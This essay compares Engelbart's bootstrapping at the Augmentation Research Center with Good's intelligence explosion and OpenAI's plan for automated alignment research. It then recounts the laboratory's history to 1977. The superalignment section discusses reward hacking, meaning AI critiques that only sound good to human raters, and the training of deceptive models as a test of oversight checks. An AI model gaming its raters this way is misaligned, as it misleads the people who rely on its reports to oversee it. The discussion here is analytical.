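# Engelbart's bootstrapping as a precedent for AI self-improvement and AI-assisted alignment research

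## Engelbart's bootstrapping plan and the two AI plans that resemble it

Bootstrapping is a strategy in which a research team uses its own results to improve the way it does research. The American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) proposed it in 1962. His team was to build computer tools for thinking and writing, use them every day, and so build the next tools faster. Two later ideas about artificial intelligence (AI) describe a similar loop. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a machine cleverer still. In 2022 and 2023 the AI company OpenAI announced plans for AI systems that would do the research needed to make later AI systems safe. Of the three loops, only Engelbart's has a finished history, because a funded laboratory spent the 1960s and much of the 1970s trying to run it. That history is some evidence about how far the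 AI loops could go.

As a radar technician in the Navy, Engelbart saw that a screen could display information. According to *A Lifetime Pursuit*, a short biography by his daughter Christina Engelbart, he began in 1951 to picture people sitting at such screens and solving problems together. He joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1957, won approval for his own research by 1959, and spent two years on the report that contains the plan. In 1963 he received funding for a laboratory, which he later named the Augmentation Research Center (ARC). Its staff built the oN-Line System (NLS), a computer system for writing, linking and sharing documents, and used it for their own work.

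### The 1962 research plan

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) sorted the many aids people already use to think into four kinds: physical artifacts, language, working methods, and the training needed to use the other three. He thought engineers could redesign all four together, and he saw no reason to rule out improving human thinking as much as personal travel had improved since the days of horses and sailboats.

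Engelbart chose to augment computer programmers first and gave nine reasons. A programmer can work alone on realistic problems without a large stock of reference material, and program text has an unambiguous form that a computer can process. Programmers also used computers already, so the new methods would seem less strange to them than to people in other professions. Their work is also easier to evaluate, since few solutions to complex problems can be tested as plainly as by asking "Does it actually work?" The ninth reason mattered most to the plan. An augmentation laboratory has to write many programs, so improving programming would also improve the laboratory's own work.

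Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature", using "regenerative" in the engineering sense of positive feedback. The researchers develop ways to make people better at solving complex intellectual problems. They work on such problems themselves, so they are among the people they are trying to help.

This makes it easy to confuse the tools a team is developing with the tools it is using, and Engelbart gave them separate names. "Augmentation means" are what the team is developing, and "tools and techniques" are what it works with. At the start, it has to borrow its tools and techniques from psychology, programming, display engineering, and time-and-motion study. Regeneration begins only when the team starts using something it has developed in its own work. Until then, a laboratory could turn out excellent products for years without its research getting any faster.

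For the opening phase, Activity A1, Engelbart recommended "turning loose" four to six people to get better at whatever kind of programming their own research required. He had earlier favored controlled experiments with specially trained subjects and careful record-keeping. By 1962 he wanted only enough formal method to know when an improvement had occurred and to rank two competing innovations, plus a small subgroup to monitor progress. He thought any headway would be obvious to everyone, and that if a year or so brought no obvious gain, it would be time for more scientific methods. This approach is attractive because it is fast: the team starts using rough tools early, and those tools help to build better ones. But when the people who made a tool also judge it, a modest gain is hard to distinguish from their enthusiasm.

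Engelbart planned to divide the work once A1 had reasonably confirmed the idea. Activity A2 would build tools for the researchers themselves, using the best equipment a laboratory could get. Activity A3 would turn the results into systems practical for ordinary budgets and offices, beginning with one for programmers. Engelbart wrote that A2 "is lifting itself by the bootstraps" while A3 passes its products to the world. The first general product, CAUG-I, was to contain one tool kit for solving problems and another for making tools, so that users could extend it to suit their own work. Getting people to apply the new techniques to society's most serious problems "might in fact be the most critical problem of all by then", he wrote, and he assigned that job to a further activity, A4, with special help from A3.

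### One turn of the loop

Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, used an imaginary typewriter to show how one gain leads to others. The writer runs a hand-held stylus along a line in an old draft and the machine types a copy, so the writer can build a new draft by rearranging pieces of earlier ones. The direct gain is only less retyping. But a person who can reorder a draft easily can start by writing ideas down freely and sort them out afterwards, keep side files up to date, and then take on working procedures that used to be too much trouble.

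A text editor does something similar for a programming team. Suppose the people in A1 build a plain screen editor and write their next programs in it. Revisions that took an afternoon now take an hour, so they try more variants. They also begin to attach short descriptive tags to pieces of program text, which Engelbart had suggested as a way to let the computer answer questions about a program. With the tags, they have a use for a search command for the first time. They use the first editor to write a second one that includes search. They finish it sooner, and they have a better idea of what to put in it. They complete one turn of the loop when they move their daily work into the second editor.

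If the team spends half its time writing and revising text, and the editor doubles the speed of that half, a week's work takes three-quarters of a week. Even an infinitely fast editor would leave half a week, because the other half goes on deciding what to build, waiting for the machine and finding out why a program fails. The *closure* of an improvement cycle is the share of its steps that benefit from the improvement. A *bottleneck* is a step that does not speed up with the rest and so limits the whole cycle. Engelbart would presumably have answered that the halves are not fixed. On the 1963 account, a change low in a person's repertory of skills can spread upward, so that easier editing leads to better planning too. How far such changes spread is an empirical question, and it also affects the *loop gain*, k, the size of the next improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible.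 The process grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

People do or approve some step in every round of this cycle before the next can start. Such a cycle is *human-in-the-loop*.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In Good's loop, people take part only in the first round. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use. Good's argument is the classic statement of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved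 systems are better at making the next improvement.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained how one generation of machines could design a more intelligent one. Suppose people build a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It can design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design, and therefore more intelligent than itself, since people designed it. Similar reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers then put the argument as three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and if that happens, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

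The argument depends on the word "similar". Each machine in a series can be more intelligent than the last and the series can still level off, if the gains run 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. Good's reasoning implies that intelligence keeps rising, but an explosion requires a further assumption about the size of each step. Chalmers' own illustration makes this assumption explicit. If every generation takes two years of the designers' working time and yields a designer twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers noted that physical limits would stop the series at some point. The example still differs from Engelbart's loop, where the tools improve but the people using them think at the same speed in every round.

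Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers conceded that a shortage of resources is hard to classify, since it could prevent designers from using an ability or could mean they never had it. For a forecast, this distinction matters less than the delay that the qualification allows for. The argument is about what machines could do, and how long they would take depends partly on outside conditions.

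Good attached a different kind of condition. In a passage quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, he calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The machine itself is supposed to supply the method for controlling it. Nearly sixty years later, a company made a similar idea its research plan.

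### The plan to automate alignment research

*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In 2022, OpenAI's main alignment method was to have people rate a language model's answers and train the model toward the answers they preferred. This method depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad, so it fails on *hard-to-supervise tasks*, whose results people cannot reliably check, such as judging whether a safety argument is sound.

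OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) is an early public statement of the proposed remedy. The company planned to build and align a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, hand it more and more of the work, and keep human researchers mainly as reviewers. These systems would help make their successors better aligned. This is *automated alignment research*, in which AI systems propose, run and interpret the experiments.

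The following July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to pursue the idea and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align systems much smarter than people, though OpenAI said that success was not guaranteed. The immediate goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI could then run on an enormous scale. To check that this researcher was trustworthy, the team would use AI to help evaluate AI, search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether the tests detected them.

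Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, described the loop in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The first automated researchers would work out how to align a more capable next version of themselves, rather than attack the whole problem, and in this way "you kind of bootstrap your way up". Leike wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks to multiply research output a hundred or a thousand times. The arithmetic is the same as for the text editor. If people must still do one hour of work in every hundred, output can rise at most a hundredfold, however fast the machines are.

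The plan depends on the claim that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. Leike's example was that people are bad at finding bugs in a program but can often confirm one at once if a second model points it out. OpenAI had some evidence for this by 2022, having found that people checking summaries caught 50 percent more flaws, on average, when a model supplied critical comments. But a flawed summary is much easier to recognize than a flawed research program. Filan also worried that training might produce critiques that merely sound good to people, and that people relying on them would increasingly approve things that sound good. This would be *reward hacking*, or scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. Leike agreed that this was one of the key things to figure out, and hoped to measure the effect by deliberately training a deceptive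 model and seeing whether the AI-assisted checks flagged it. He also acknowledged that the task he cared about most had no ground truth to check against, whereas Engelbart had picked programmers partly because their work does.

The alignment plan is also hard to separate from Good's loop. Leike divided the work into ordinary machine-learning engineering (writing experiments, running them and reading the results) and the less defined task of deciding which alignment experiments are worth doing. He expected the engineering to be automated in any case. *AI R&D automation* is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produce new AI, with or without people directing it, and a system that can do this work for safety can also do it for capability. Leike replied to this concern that large training runs take months, so a more capable successor would not appear overnight. He also argued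 that alignment researchers, being few, would gain more from the same help than the much larger group working on capability. This second argument holds only if AI helps both groups equally, as he acknowledged. OpenAI had already noted a more serious limit of its approach, which is that the least capable models that can help with alignment might be too dangerous to use unless someone has aligned them first.

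OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before its four years were up and after both leaders had left, and moved its work into other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The company kept the broader ambition. As of September 2026, it hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Chen's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

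### The three loops side by side

| | Engelbart's bootstrapping | Good's intelligence explosion | OpenAI's automated alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is improved | People's tools, language, methods and training, starting with programming | The intelligence of machines, including their skill at designing machines | Methods for aligning AI systems |
| Who does the improving | A few researchers using their own tools | People in the first round, machines after that | AI systems, with people doing a shrinking share |
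| What carries a gain into the next round | The researchers move their daily work into the new tool | The new machine designs its successor | Each automated researcher helps to align the next version |
| Who judges that it is a gain | The researchers, helped by a small evaluation group | Good names no judge | Human researchers, with AI help |
| What outsiders must adopt | Nothing at first; later, whole systems and ways of working | Nothing | OpenAI's evidence that the problem is solved |

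The entry on judging in Good's column reflects his assumption that a better machine is recognizably better, or that it doesn't matter whether anyone recognizes it. That seems fair for raw speed, but recognizing whether a machine is better is most of the problem in alignment.

### What a precedent can add to a forecast

A single able team that fed its results back into its own work and failed to accelerate would refute the claim that every such team accelerates. One success would show that such acceleration is possible. A historical case can also reveal factors that an abstract argument leaves out. Good's argument doesn't include budgets, employers or customers, and Engelbart's laboratory had all of them. In Chalmers' terms, a laboratory's record is little evidence of what superhuman designers could do, and rather better evidence of the circumstances that might keep any designer from doing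 it.

We can't estimate a rate or a probability from a single precedent. There was no comparison lab with the same people, budget and years as Engelbart's ARC but without bootstrapping, so even if ARC's outcome were clear, its cause would be open to dispute. OpenAI warned that after a major discontinuity, most lessons from aligning its 2022 models might not be directly useful for more advanced ones. Lessons from ARC may transfer even less, because a 1960s laboratory that built tools for people is much more different from advanced AI than the 2022 models are.

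How far Engelbart's experience applies to AI therefore depends on whether the AI loop contains the step that slowed his laboratory. If that step was people learning new methods, his experience is weak evidence about machines that copy a skill in full from one version to the next. If it was slow acceptance by outsiders, his experience applies more to OpenAI's 2023 plan than to Good's machines. Good's machines need no one's acceptance to design their successors, although the companies that build them do need customers to pay for the computers. OpenAI, however, counted the alignment problem as solved only once it had evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers.

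## What happened at Engelbart's laboratory, 1963 to 1977

Engelbart planned to build tools good enough that his researchers would do their daily work in them. The laboratory achieved this in about five years. It then tried to win over a second group of users, the people building an early computer network, but mostly failed. During the 1970s the laboratory lost many of its best programmers and the freedom to set its own goals, and in 1977 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) sold what remained.

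### The laboratory moves into its own system

J. C. R. Licklider took charge of computing research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in late 1962, and by early 1963 he was funding Engelbart. In *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, a history he wrote in the 1980s, Engelbart described the first year as very unproductive. Licklider wanted him to run his display from a computer in Santa Monica over a data line. The small machine at Engelbart's end cost more than $100,000, and after a crash someone had to reload the program and the working file from paper tape. An unexpected grant from Robert Taylor, a psychologist then at NASA, kept the project going, and around 1964 the team got a better machine.

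In an early controlled experiment, the team measured how fast people could select text on a screen with each of several pointing devices, and counted the time lost to correcting mistakes. The mouse consistently beat the others. The researchers left all the devices attached for some months so that people could use whichever they preferred, and dropped the others when everyone chose the mouse. Engelbart had wanted this kind of test for ranking competing innovations. But selecting text is a small part of research, so the result is weak evidence of how fast the laboratory as a whole was improving.

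By 1968 NLS ran on a computer that served twelve screens at once, ten of them in staff offices. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes how the staff broke all text into short numbered statements arranged as an outline. A reader could jump to any statement, follow a reference from one to another, or view only the top levels of the outline or the first line of each statement. The staff wrote programs in the same form, and they aimed to put all their work into the system, including plans, designs, memos and scratch notes. Engelbart and English wrote that they had designed the system for their own experiment and did not intend it for a general community of users.

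On December 9, 1968, Engelbart demonstrated NLS at a conference in San Francisco. He sat on stage in front of a 20-foot screen, connected by telephone line and leased microwave links to colleagues at the laboratory about 30 miles away. For 90 minutes he rearranged lists, moved between linked passages and shared a screen with a colleague in Menlo Park, whose face appeared beside the text. This was the mouse's first public appearance. The audience gave the team a standing ovation, according to Rheingold (1985), and a programmer in the hall, Charles Irby, was so impressed that he talked his way into a job at ARC. Engelbart thought that everybody would now start to augment, but he later said that "it didn't happen."

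The number of people doing this work is uncertain. Engelbart remembered a staff of about 18 in 1969, whereas Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, put the number at about 30. A staff list that ARC drew up around 1970 has 26 names.

The clearest example of bootstrapping at ARC came in 1970, when the laboratory outgrew its computer and ordered a PDP-10. The programmers had to rewrite NLS for the new machine, and they used NLS on the old one to do it. The old computer translated their code into PDP-10 instructions, which they sent over the ARPANET, ARPA's new network of research computers, to a PDP-10 at the University of Utah. They ran the code there, looked for errors, and corrected them in NLS. They used the link daily from August 1970 to January 1971, with up to three programmers on it at a time. The new version could divide the screen into several windows,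 and the staff moved their work into it, completing one cycle of the bootstrapping Engelbart had planned.

Daily use also influenced what the team built. The programmers dropped a feature that drew a file's outline as a tree, because hardly anyone used it. When the researchers noticed that people with a common problem tended to gather around one screen, they shifted their main goal from helping individuals to helping teams.

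There appears to be no record of a measured gain in the team's own speed. Engelbart recalled that moving NLS to the PDP-10 took a "remarkably short time" and credited this partly to the network and partly to NLS, but he gave no figure. The nearest thing to a figure is a guess about the network's effect. In *Network Information Center and Computer Augmented Team Interaction*, Engelbart (1971) estimated that the conversion would have taken "perhaps three times as long" without the link to Utah. The alternatives he had in mind were carrying magnetic tapes between computers or running the old and new machines side by side for months. *Advanced Intellect-Augmentation Techniques* (Engelbart, 1972) describes everyday work in an augmented office to give "a subjective impression" of it.

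Engelbart planned a monitoring group in 1962, but nobody seems to have published any comparison it made of the team's output before and after NLS. Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret, because ARC kept hiring throughout and was on its fifth computer by 1971.

The staff also had a lot of work that NLS may not have sped up much. According to a 1970 report quoted in MacManus's *1969*, they had written many special programming languages to help build the system, which had made compiling, loading and debugging it complicated. They spent more effort maintaining the displays than any other part of the equipment. Some also grew tired of being their own test subjects. Rheingold writes that the system was meant to "transcend itself every six to eight months", so its users had to adopt new roles and habits each time. ARC brought in a psychologist, James Fadiman, who found that people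 resisted learning the system and then resisted just as strongly when asked to give it up.

### The Network Information Center

ARC's next users were to come from the ARPANET. Taylor, who had moved to ARPA, raised the idea of a network with Engelbart in 1966, and Engelbart remembered thinking, "Why would anyone want to do that?" Many other ARPA-funded researchers also disliked the idea because they expected it to interfere with their projects. By April 1967, when ARPA presented the plan to all of them, Engelbart had seen a use for it. The network would connect computer specialists all over the country, and they could become the first community outside ARC to work in NLS. He volunteered to run a Network Information Center (NIC) for them, though his staff were not pleased when he told them.

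The NIC's official job was to be the network's library, which meant collecting technical documents, keeping a catalog, sending out paper copies and answering questions by telephone. Engelbart also hoped that the NIC would lead the network's users to write, study and discuss their documents in NLS, and that some of them would take an interest in augmentation and help develop it.

Neither ARPA nor the users had asked for this. Bardini and Friedewald recount that ARPA gave Engelbart no guidelines on what the NIC should provide. When he asked the other research groups what they wanted, some saw little need for the center, and others thought it should lead in setting conventions for the whole network.

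In his 1971 report to ARPA, Engelbart described the difficulty of launching a service for "a clientele that we didn't see or hear". He decided to start by getting people to talk to each other in public. Each site on the network was to appoint a station agent to look after the NIC's documents and help colleagues use them, and a second person to handle technical questions. ARC set up a toll-free telephone line. It also accepted messages in almost any form, including handwritten letters, and copied, indexed and circulated them. This was a slow, manual version of what NLS already did inside the laboratory, and Engelbart hoped it would create demand for NLS itself.

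According to a notice from around the end of 1970, now in the online archive of the Computer History Museum (2018), ARC's online services would be available as soon as the PDP-10 was working, which was expected early in 1971. The change of computers took longer than that. By June, Engelbart was planning a limited trial, followed by regular access from August, then more users and message delivery from October. The NIC went online late in 1971.

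Many of the people who tried NLS over the network found it hard to learn, according to an obituary essay on Engelbart from the Computer History Museum. It also demanded a lot from the slow connections of the time, so they used "dumber but faster tools" to get the NIC's information. Richard Watson, who had recently joined ARC, went to a meeting of the network's designers in Illinois. In an internal memo of January 1972, he reported that ARC and the NIC were "somewhat of a joke" there and that acquaintances kept asking him why he had gone to work for them. He was writing about the pressures on ARC, so he may have emphasized the worst of what he heard.

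Engelbart remembered the problem differently. In his account, the network grew so fast that the NIC had to cut back the services he had planned. Both accounts could be true, because if most users wanted only a directory and a library, every new site added to the work Engelbart cared about least.

ARC eventually found customers for NLS. It rented computer time from a company called Tymshare and offered NLS over the ARPANET to offices in the Defense Department, along with trainers. Several corporations also subscribed. But these customers wanted NLS for their own office work, while Engelbart had been looking for people who would help him improve it.

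### The Journal and its simpler rivals

Engelbart wanted the network to adopt the Journal more than any other part of NLS. It was a permanent shared record of everything that members of a group wrote to each other. He had conceived it by 1966, and his staff began building it in 1969 and were using it regularly by 1970–71. The name refers to scientific journals. Engelbart wanted the Journal to do for a team what they do for a discipline, with publication in about a day.

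An author wrote a message or document in NLS and submitted it to the Journal. The system numbered it, stored it in a form nobody could change, and listed it in catalogs by author and keyword. It alerted the addressees when they next logged in. Later writers could link directly to any passage, so a reader could trace an argument back through the memos that led to it. Engelbart called this "recorded dialog". The Journal received more than 30,000 entries in five years, according to Bardini and Friedewald, who drew on it for much of their history of the laboratory. They found it a powerful tool for spreading news and trying out half-formed ideas, but were less sure that it ever helped with planning, which its designers had intended it to do.

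Engelbart first meant to let authors choose whether to record a message in the Journal, but he made recording compulsory because he expected them to record too little. One person apparently never managed to submit anything because the permanence was too daunting. Another objected so strongly that they may have left the laboratory sooner. Engelbart wrote that after a year or so, essentially everyone used the Journal as a matter of course. This was a success for the method, though in a laboratory whose director could order people to take part.

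He had no such power over the network. The Journal also depended on having all its users on one computer, where delivering a message meant only telling someone to look at a file. Engelbart thought of the NIC as the place where the network's users would meet, so he saw no need for programs that carried messages between computers. Other people on the network wrote such programs, which were simple and not very powerful but let people send mail from the machines they already used. To use the Journal, they would presumably have had to log in to ARC's computer and learn NLS, and they would have gained little until their correspondents did the same.

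Bardini and Friedewald conclude that NLS mail was kept from spreading between 1971 and 1977 by the simpler programs, and was never exposed outside ARC. The laboratory's own staff worked on the alternatives. In July 1971 Watson published a proposal for a standard network mailbox (listed in Gust's bibliography in *NLS / Augment Project*, 2006). ARC could contribute to the network's mail standards, but it could not make NLS the network's mail system.

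### The year of the PODs

In 1972 Engelbart reorganized the laboratory, setting up three parallel activities: one to carry out the work, one to set its goals, and one to represent the staff as people. The third, called the Personal and Organizational Development Activity (PODAC), began in January. Engelbart divided everyone into four groups called PODs, each with a mix of ages, sexes, professions and lengths of service, and required them to meet for at least two hours a week.

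The PODs first talked about children, philosophies of life and what hippies were really like, then moved on to ARC. According to the notes of one meeting, people were unhappy with the lack of clear roles and goals, and felt that "Doug goes off in a corner and hatches ideas" and then surprises them. Members of another POD worried that ARC was turning into a service operation and doing less research. A third set of minutes records complaints about systems, including the Journal, that the staff built in a hurry for an urgent need and never redesigned.

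These records were made at the time, so they are better evidence than memories collected decades later. But they come from meetings that Engelbart had set up partly to bring out such feelings, and most laboratories have no comparable archive of staff grievances. The records show what people at ARC complained about, but it is harder to tell whether they complained more than people elsewhere.

When the PODs reviewed the experiment after three months, some thought it very successful and others wanted to end it. In July Walter Bass, who chaired the committee in charge, wrote in the Journal, "Frankly we don't know what the hell is going on." He suggested that the committee, and perhaps the whole arrangement, deserved to be abolished.

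One POD had meanwhile invited an organizational consultant, Gus Matzorkis, to visit. His report, added to the Journal in September 1972, was the last entry about PODAC. Matzorkis saw a clash of personal values that the staff mostly did not acknowledge, and more formality than a visitor would expect. He also thought people spent too much time on past decisions and "unfinished business". Above all, he found that relations between Engelbart and everyone else set the tone of the laboratory more than a leader's relations with staff do in most workplaces.

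Another POD looked into est (Erhard Seminars Training), a self-help course that had started in San Francisco the previous October. Bass took the course, came back enthusiastic, and told his colleagues that its theory had much in common with augmentation. Engelbart offered to pay half the fee for any staff member who wanted to go, and he later served on est's board for a time.

The Journal has no entries on what happened next. The fullest account is in a 1982 book by the computer scientist Jacques Vallée, who called it "composite, imaginary, fictionalized". In Vallée's story, staff members who have taken the course press their colleagues to take it too, then look for people to blame for the project's troubles until a few refuse to go along. Bardini and Friedewald rely heavily on this story and consider it a thinly disguised report of real events. Vallée stood by it when Bardini interviewed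 him in 1996, and other former staff had vivid memories of the episode. Its details are still not solid evidence, and it is safer to say only that est took up a good deal of attention at ARC in 1972 and left some people upset. Est was popular in the Bay Area generally, and at least one researcher at Xerox's rival laboratory also took the course.

### Research and service on one system

The 1973 memos were again about the NIC. That year Engelbart put Watson in charge of ARC's software development and James Norton in charge of operations and user support. On October 26 Watson added a long memo to the Journal about what ARC had learned from running the NIC.

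Some of his complaints were about ARPA. Since the NIC began, ARPA had given it almost no guidance on which needs to meet or how much to spend on them. It had no procedure even for telling the NIC that a new site had joined the network. Two or three other groups were by then providing similar information.

Watson was as critical of ARC's own management, including himself. They had valued the NIC mainly for what it could do for ARC's broader goals, and had often put its priorities second. Because the NIC had to use NLS, its staff had tended to see the network's needs in terms of what NLS could do, and so had sometimes misjudged those needs. He also described a basic difficulty in doing research and providing a service on the same system. ARC had not designed NLS for many of the NIC's functions, and had not finished it in the detail a service needs. Researchers kept changing the system while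 customers kept asking for other changes, so a new problem disrupted the plan every day or week.

Elizabeth "Jake" Feinler, who ran the NIC, replied the same day. Only three entries separate the two memos in the Journal, which on this occasion worked much as Engelbart had intended. She agreed that there was a conflict, but thought the solution was for ARC to take the NIC seriously. She said her colleagues treated it as a "foster child" and its staff as a nuisance or as "system hogs". She wanted equal standing for them, and argued that sharing resources and finding information over a network could be a new area of research. Feinler thought the NIC was worth running for its own sake, whereas Engelbart had seen it as a way to develop NLS further.

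A week or so later a programmer, Donald "Smokey" Wallace, offered a third view. In a memo called "Of Mice and Man", he proposed that Engelbart was deliberately experimenting on his staff, using fuzzy goals and indecisive management to produce "creative frustration", which might lead to a breakthrough in programming. Bardini and Friedewald read this as a renewed declaration of faith in Engelbart's purpose. It sounds at least half like a joke, but either way it suggests that some of the staff found the goals as unclear as they had before PODAC.

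### Departures, the end of ARPA's support and the sale

By then many of the people who had built NLS had left. Xerox had opened its well-funded Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) nearby in 1970, and Taylor was soon in charge of its computing laboratory. Bill English, who had built the mouse and made the 1968 demonstration work, left ARC for PARC by 1971. Jeff Rulifson went at about the same time, and Irby, Bill Duvall and Bill Paxton followed during the 1970s. All five had been central to NLS. According to the Computer History Museum, people joked bitterly at the time that ARC was a training program for PARC. Of the 26 people on ARC's staff list from around 1970, at least nine had left by the middle of 1971.

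Engelbart recalled that ARC's staff kept growing and reached about 45 in 1976, but Rheingold wrote that it fell from a peak of 35 to a dozen soon after ARPA withdrew. The accounts are hard to reconcile unless the two men counted different groups of people.

Sources also disagree about when ARPA withdrew. Its contract with ARC for the two years to February 1972 was worth $2.4 million. Bardini and Friedewald write that it stopped funding ARC in 1974, and Rheingold gives 1975. In Engelbart's own account, significant support from ARPA and the Air Force continued until 1977, but from 1974 it was increasingly for projects that other organizations had defined, such as the National Software Works. The year 1974 matters most for the history of bootstrapping, because ARC then lost the funding for its own program. Engelbart wrote that work on augmentation along the lines he had planned "virtually stopped".

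SRI's managers decided that a large software system with outside customers did not belong in a research institute. They advertised it and in 1977 sold the business to Tymshare, which was already running the computer for ARC's customers. Tymshare renamed the system Augment and marketed it as office automation, which Engelbart compared to bringing in a bulldozer to help people work in their back yards. He had moved to Tymshare with his software, and found that businesses did not want to pursue his program either.

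## Explanations of why the gains did not spread

Engelbart wanted NLS to make his own researchers faster at building tools, and he wanted those tools to help people elsewhere. Either goal could have failed without the other. Most explanations of what went wrong at ARC are about the second goal, and we can't tell from them whether the first failed too.

Admirers of the laboratory believe that it did speed up. *A Difficult, Unforgettable Idea* (Communications of the ACM, 2009) quotes Andries van Dam, a computer scientist at Brown University, on the "very fast progressive refinement cycles" that raised the group's "collective IQ". In the Doug Engelbart Institute's *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ*, Christina Engelbart credits her father's strategy with more innovations than "probably any other computer lab" has produced. But a long list of inventions doesn't show that the rate of invention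 rose. The mouse, linked documents and the shared screen all existed by the end of 1968, when the laboratory was five years old and its tools were still crude. ARC added much after that, including multiple windows, the Journal and a built-in help system, but by then it also had more staff. The gain inside the laboratory could therefore have been large or small.

### The time it took to learn

An NLS workstation had a mouse for one hand and a five-key keyset for the other. The user typed letters by pressing the keys in chords, as on a piano. Each key worked as one digit of a binary number, so five keys gave 31 chords, enough for the alphabet. Most commands needed only a single letter, so a practiced user could give a command with one hand while pointing with the other. According to *Working Together* (Engelbart and Lehtman, 1988), most of ARC's staff became proficient at this.

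Engelbart did not think the keyset's chords were hard to learn. In *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop* he wrote that his six-year-old children learned them in less than a week. In the early 1960s SRI used the keyset in an experiment on whether a computer could help people learn a physical skill. The experiment failed because everyone learned so fast that the researchers couldn't tell who had had the computer's help.

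To show doubters that speed mattered, Engelbart taped a brick to a pencil and had them write with it. He argued that books and academic work would have turned out very differently if writing had always been that slow, so a much faster tool might change a lot too. He also compared easy systems to tricycles. Anyone can ride a tricycle at once, but a person who spends a few hours learning to ride a bicycle can go much farther.

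This argument depends on how long a person keeps using the system. Suppose that learning it halves someone's output for a month, a loss of about 80 hours, and that it then saves them four hours a week. They come out ahead after 20 weeks. Someone who does that kind of work only one day a week needs about two years. Bootstrapping makes this worse because ARC meant to outgrow its own system every six to eight months. If each new version made people repeat even half of the learning, they would need the first ten weeks of every cycle to recover the lost time. The figures for learning time and savings are invented, but they show why frequent new versions can burden the people who use them.

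The best evidence on learning comes from outside ARC. In 1973 the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State that also managed ARC's contracts, became the first place to adopt NLS for work other than developing it. *Evaluation and Analysis of an Augmented Knowledge Workshop* (Bair, 1974) followed the laboratory's 20 users for seven months with interviews, questionnaires, direct observation and an editing test.

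Almost all of the users had been to college, and their section specialized in information science, but they resisted NLS more than Bair had expected. The manual ran to over 200 pages and was no use to beginners. Instructors taught small groups for two or three days and then stood by while people practiced. After about a month, management decided to make NLS compulsory and told the secretaries to stop typing up handwritten drafts. Some people tried to ignore the system, and others campaigned against it.

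By the end of the study, about a quarter of the users had reached what Bair called full augmentation. The rest mostly used NLS as an automatic typewriter, writing drafts by hand and then typing them in or having a secretary do it. Almost half did not know how to use the communication tools when he tested them. People who used the system for more hours a day edited faster, but those who had had it for more months were not significantly faster. Most users stopped learning new commands once they knew enough to get by. Only three had learned a quicker way of correcting text, and they were among the fastest in the test. Bair, who had also watched the staff at SRI, thought full proficiency might take years.

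People had to learn a large command language, a way of structuring files and, hardest of all, how to compose at a terminal, so the keyset chords were probably never the main difficulty.

More than half of the users said that paperwork now took less time, and 47 percent said they were more efficient, but three-quarters were neutral on whether the quality of their work had improved. The users were rating themselves, and Bair was an enthusiast who wrote his report in NLS, so the true gain could well have been smaller. If ARC's own gains were of the same kind, NLS sped up the laboratory's writing and editing but left much of the rest of its research as slow as before, so the closure of the loop was low.

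Researchers at Xerox PARC redesigned Engelbart's system around what Bardini and Friedewald call "user-friendliness", and paired the mouse with an ordinary keyboard, a combination that made no sense to him. Apple later cut the mouse from three buttons to one. Engelbart complained that this dumbed it down, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Douglas Engelbart Invented the Future*. The main reason to think that learning time mattered is that these simpler designs spread and NLS didn't. But PARC also had far more money, and its ideas reached the public on personal computers, so ease of learning wasn't the only difference.

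The keyset, Engelbart's chord keyboard, is a cleaner comparison because it needs neither a network nor an expensive machine. Chord keyboards were still on sale in 1998, but TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart* (1998) says its writer knew only a few people who used one, mostly because of hand problems. It attributes the low use to the learning that chord keyboards require. People who already typed with two hands may also have had little to gain.

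Engelbart later made some room for ease of use. He and Lehtman wanted beginners to be able to do a few simple things with very little learning, and experts to find a richer set of commands as they improved. Microsoft tried something similar in an early version of Word, which hid the advanced commands until the user asked for them. According to TidBITS, the feature flopped. Users disliked the suggestion that they couldn't handle the full menus, and the short menus left out some basic commands.

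### The cost of the equipment

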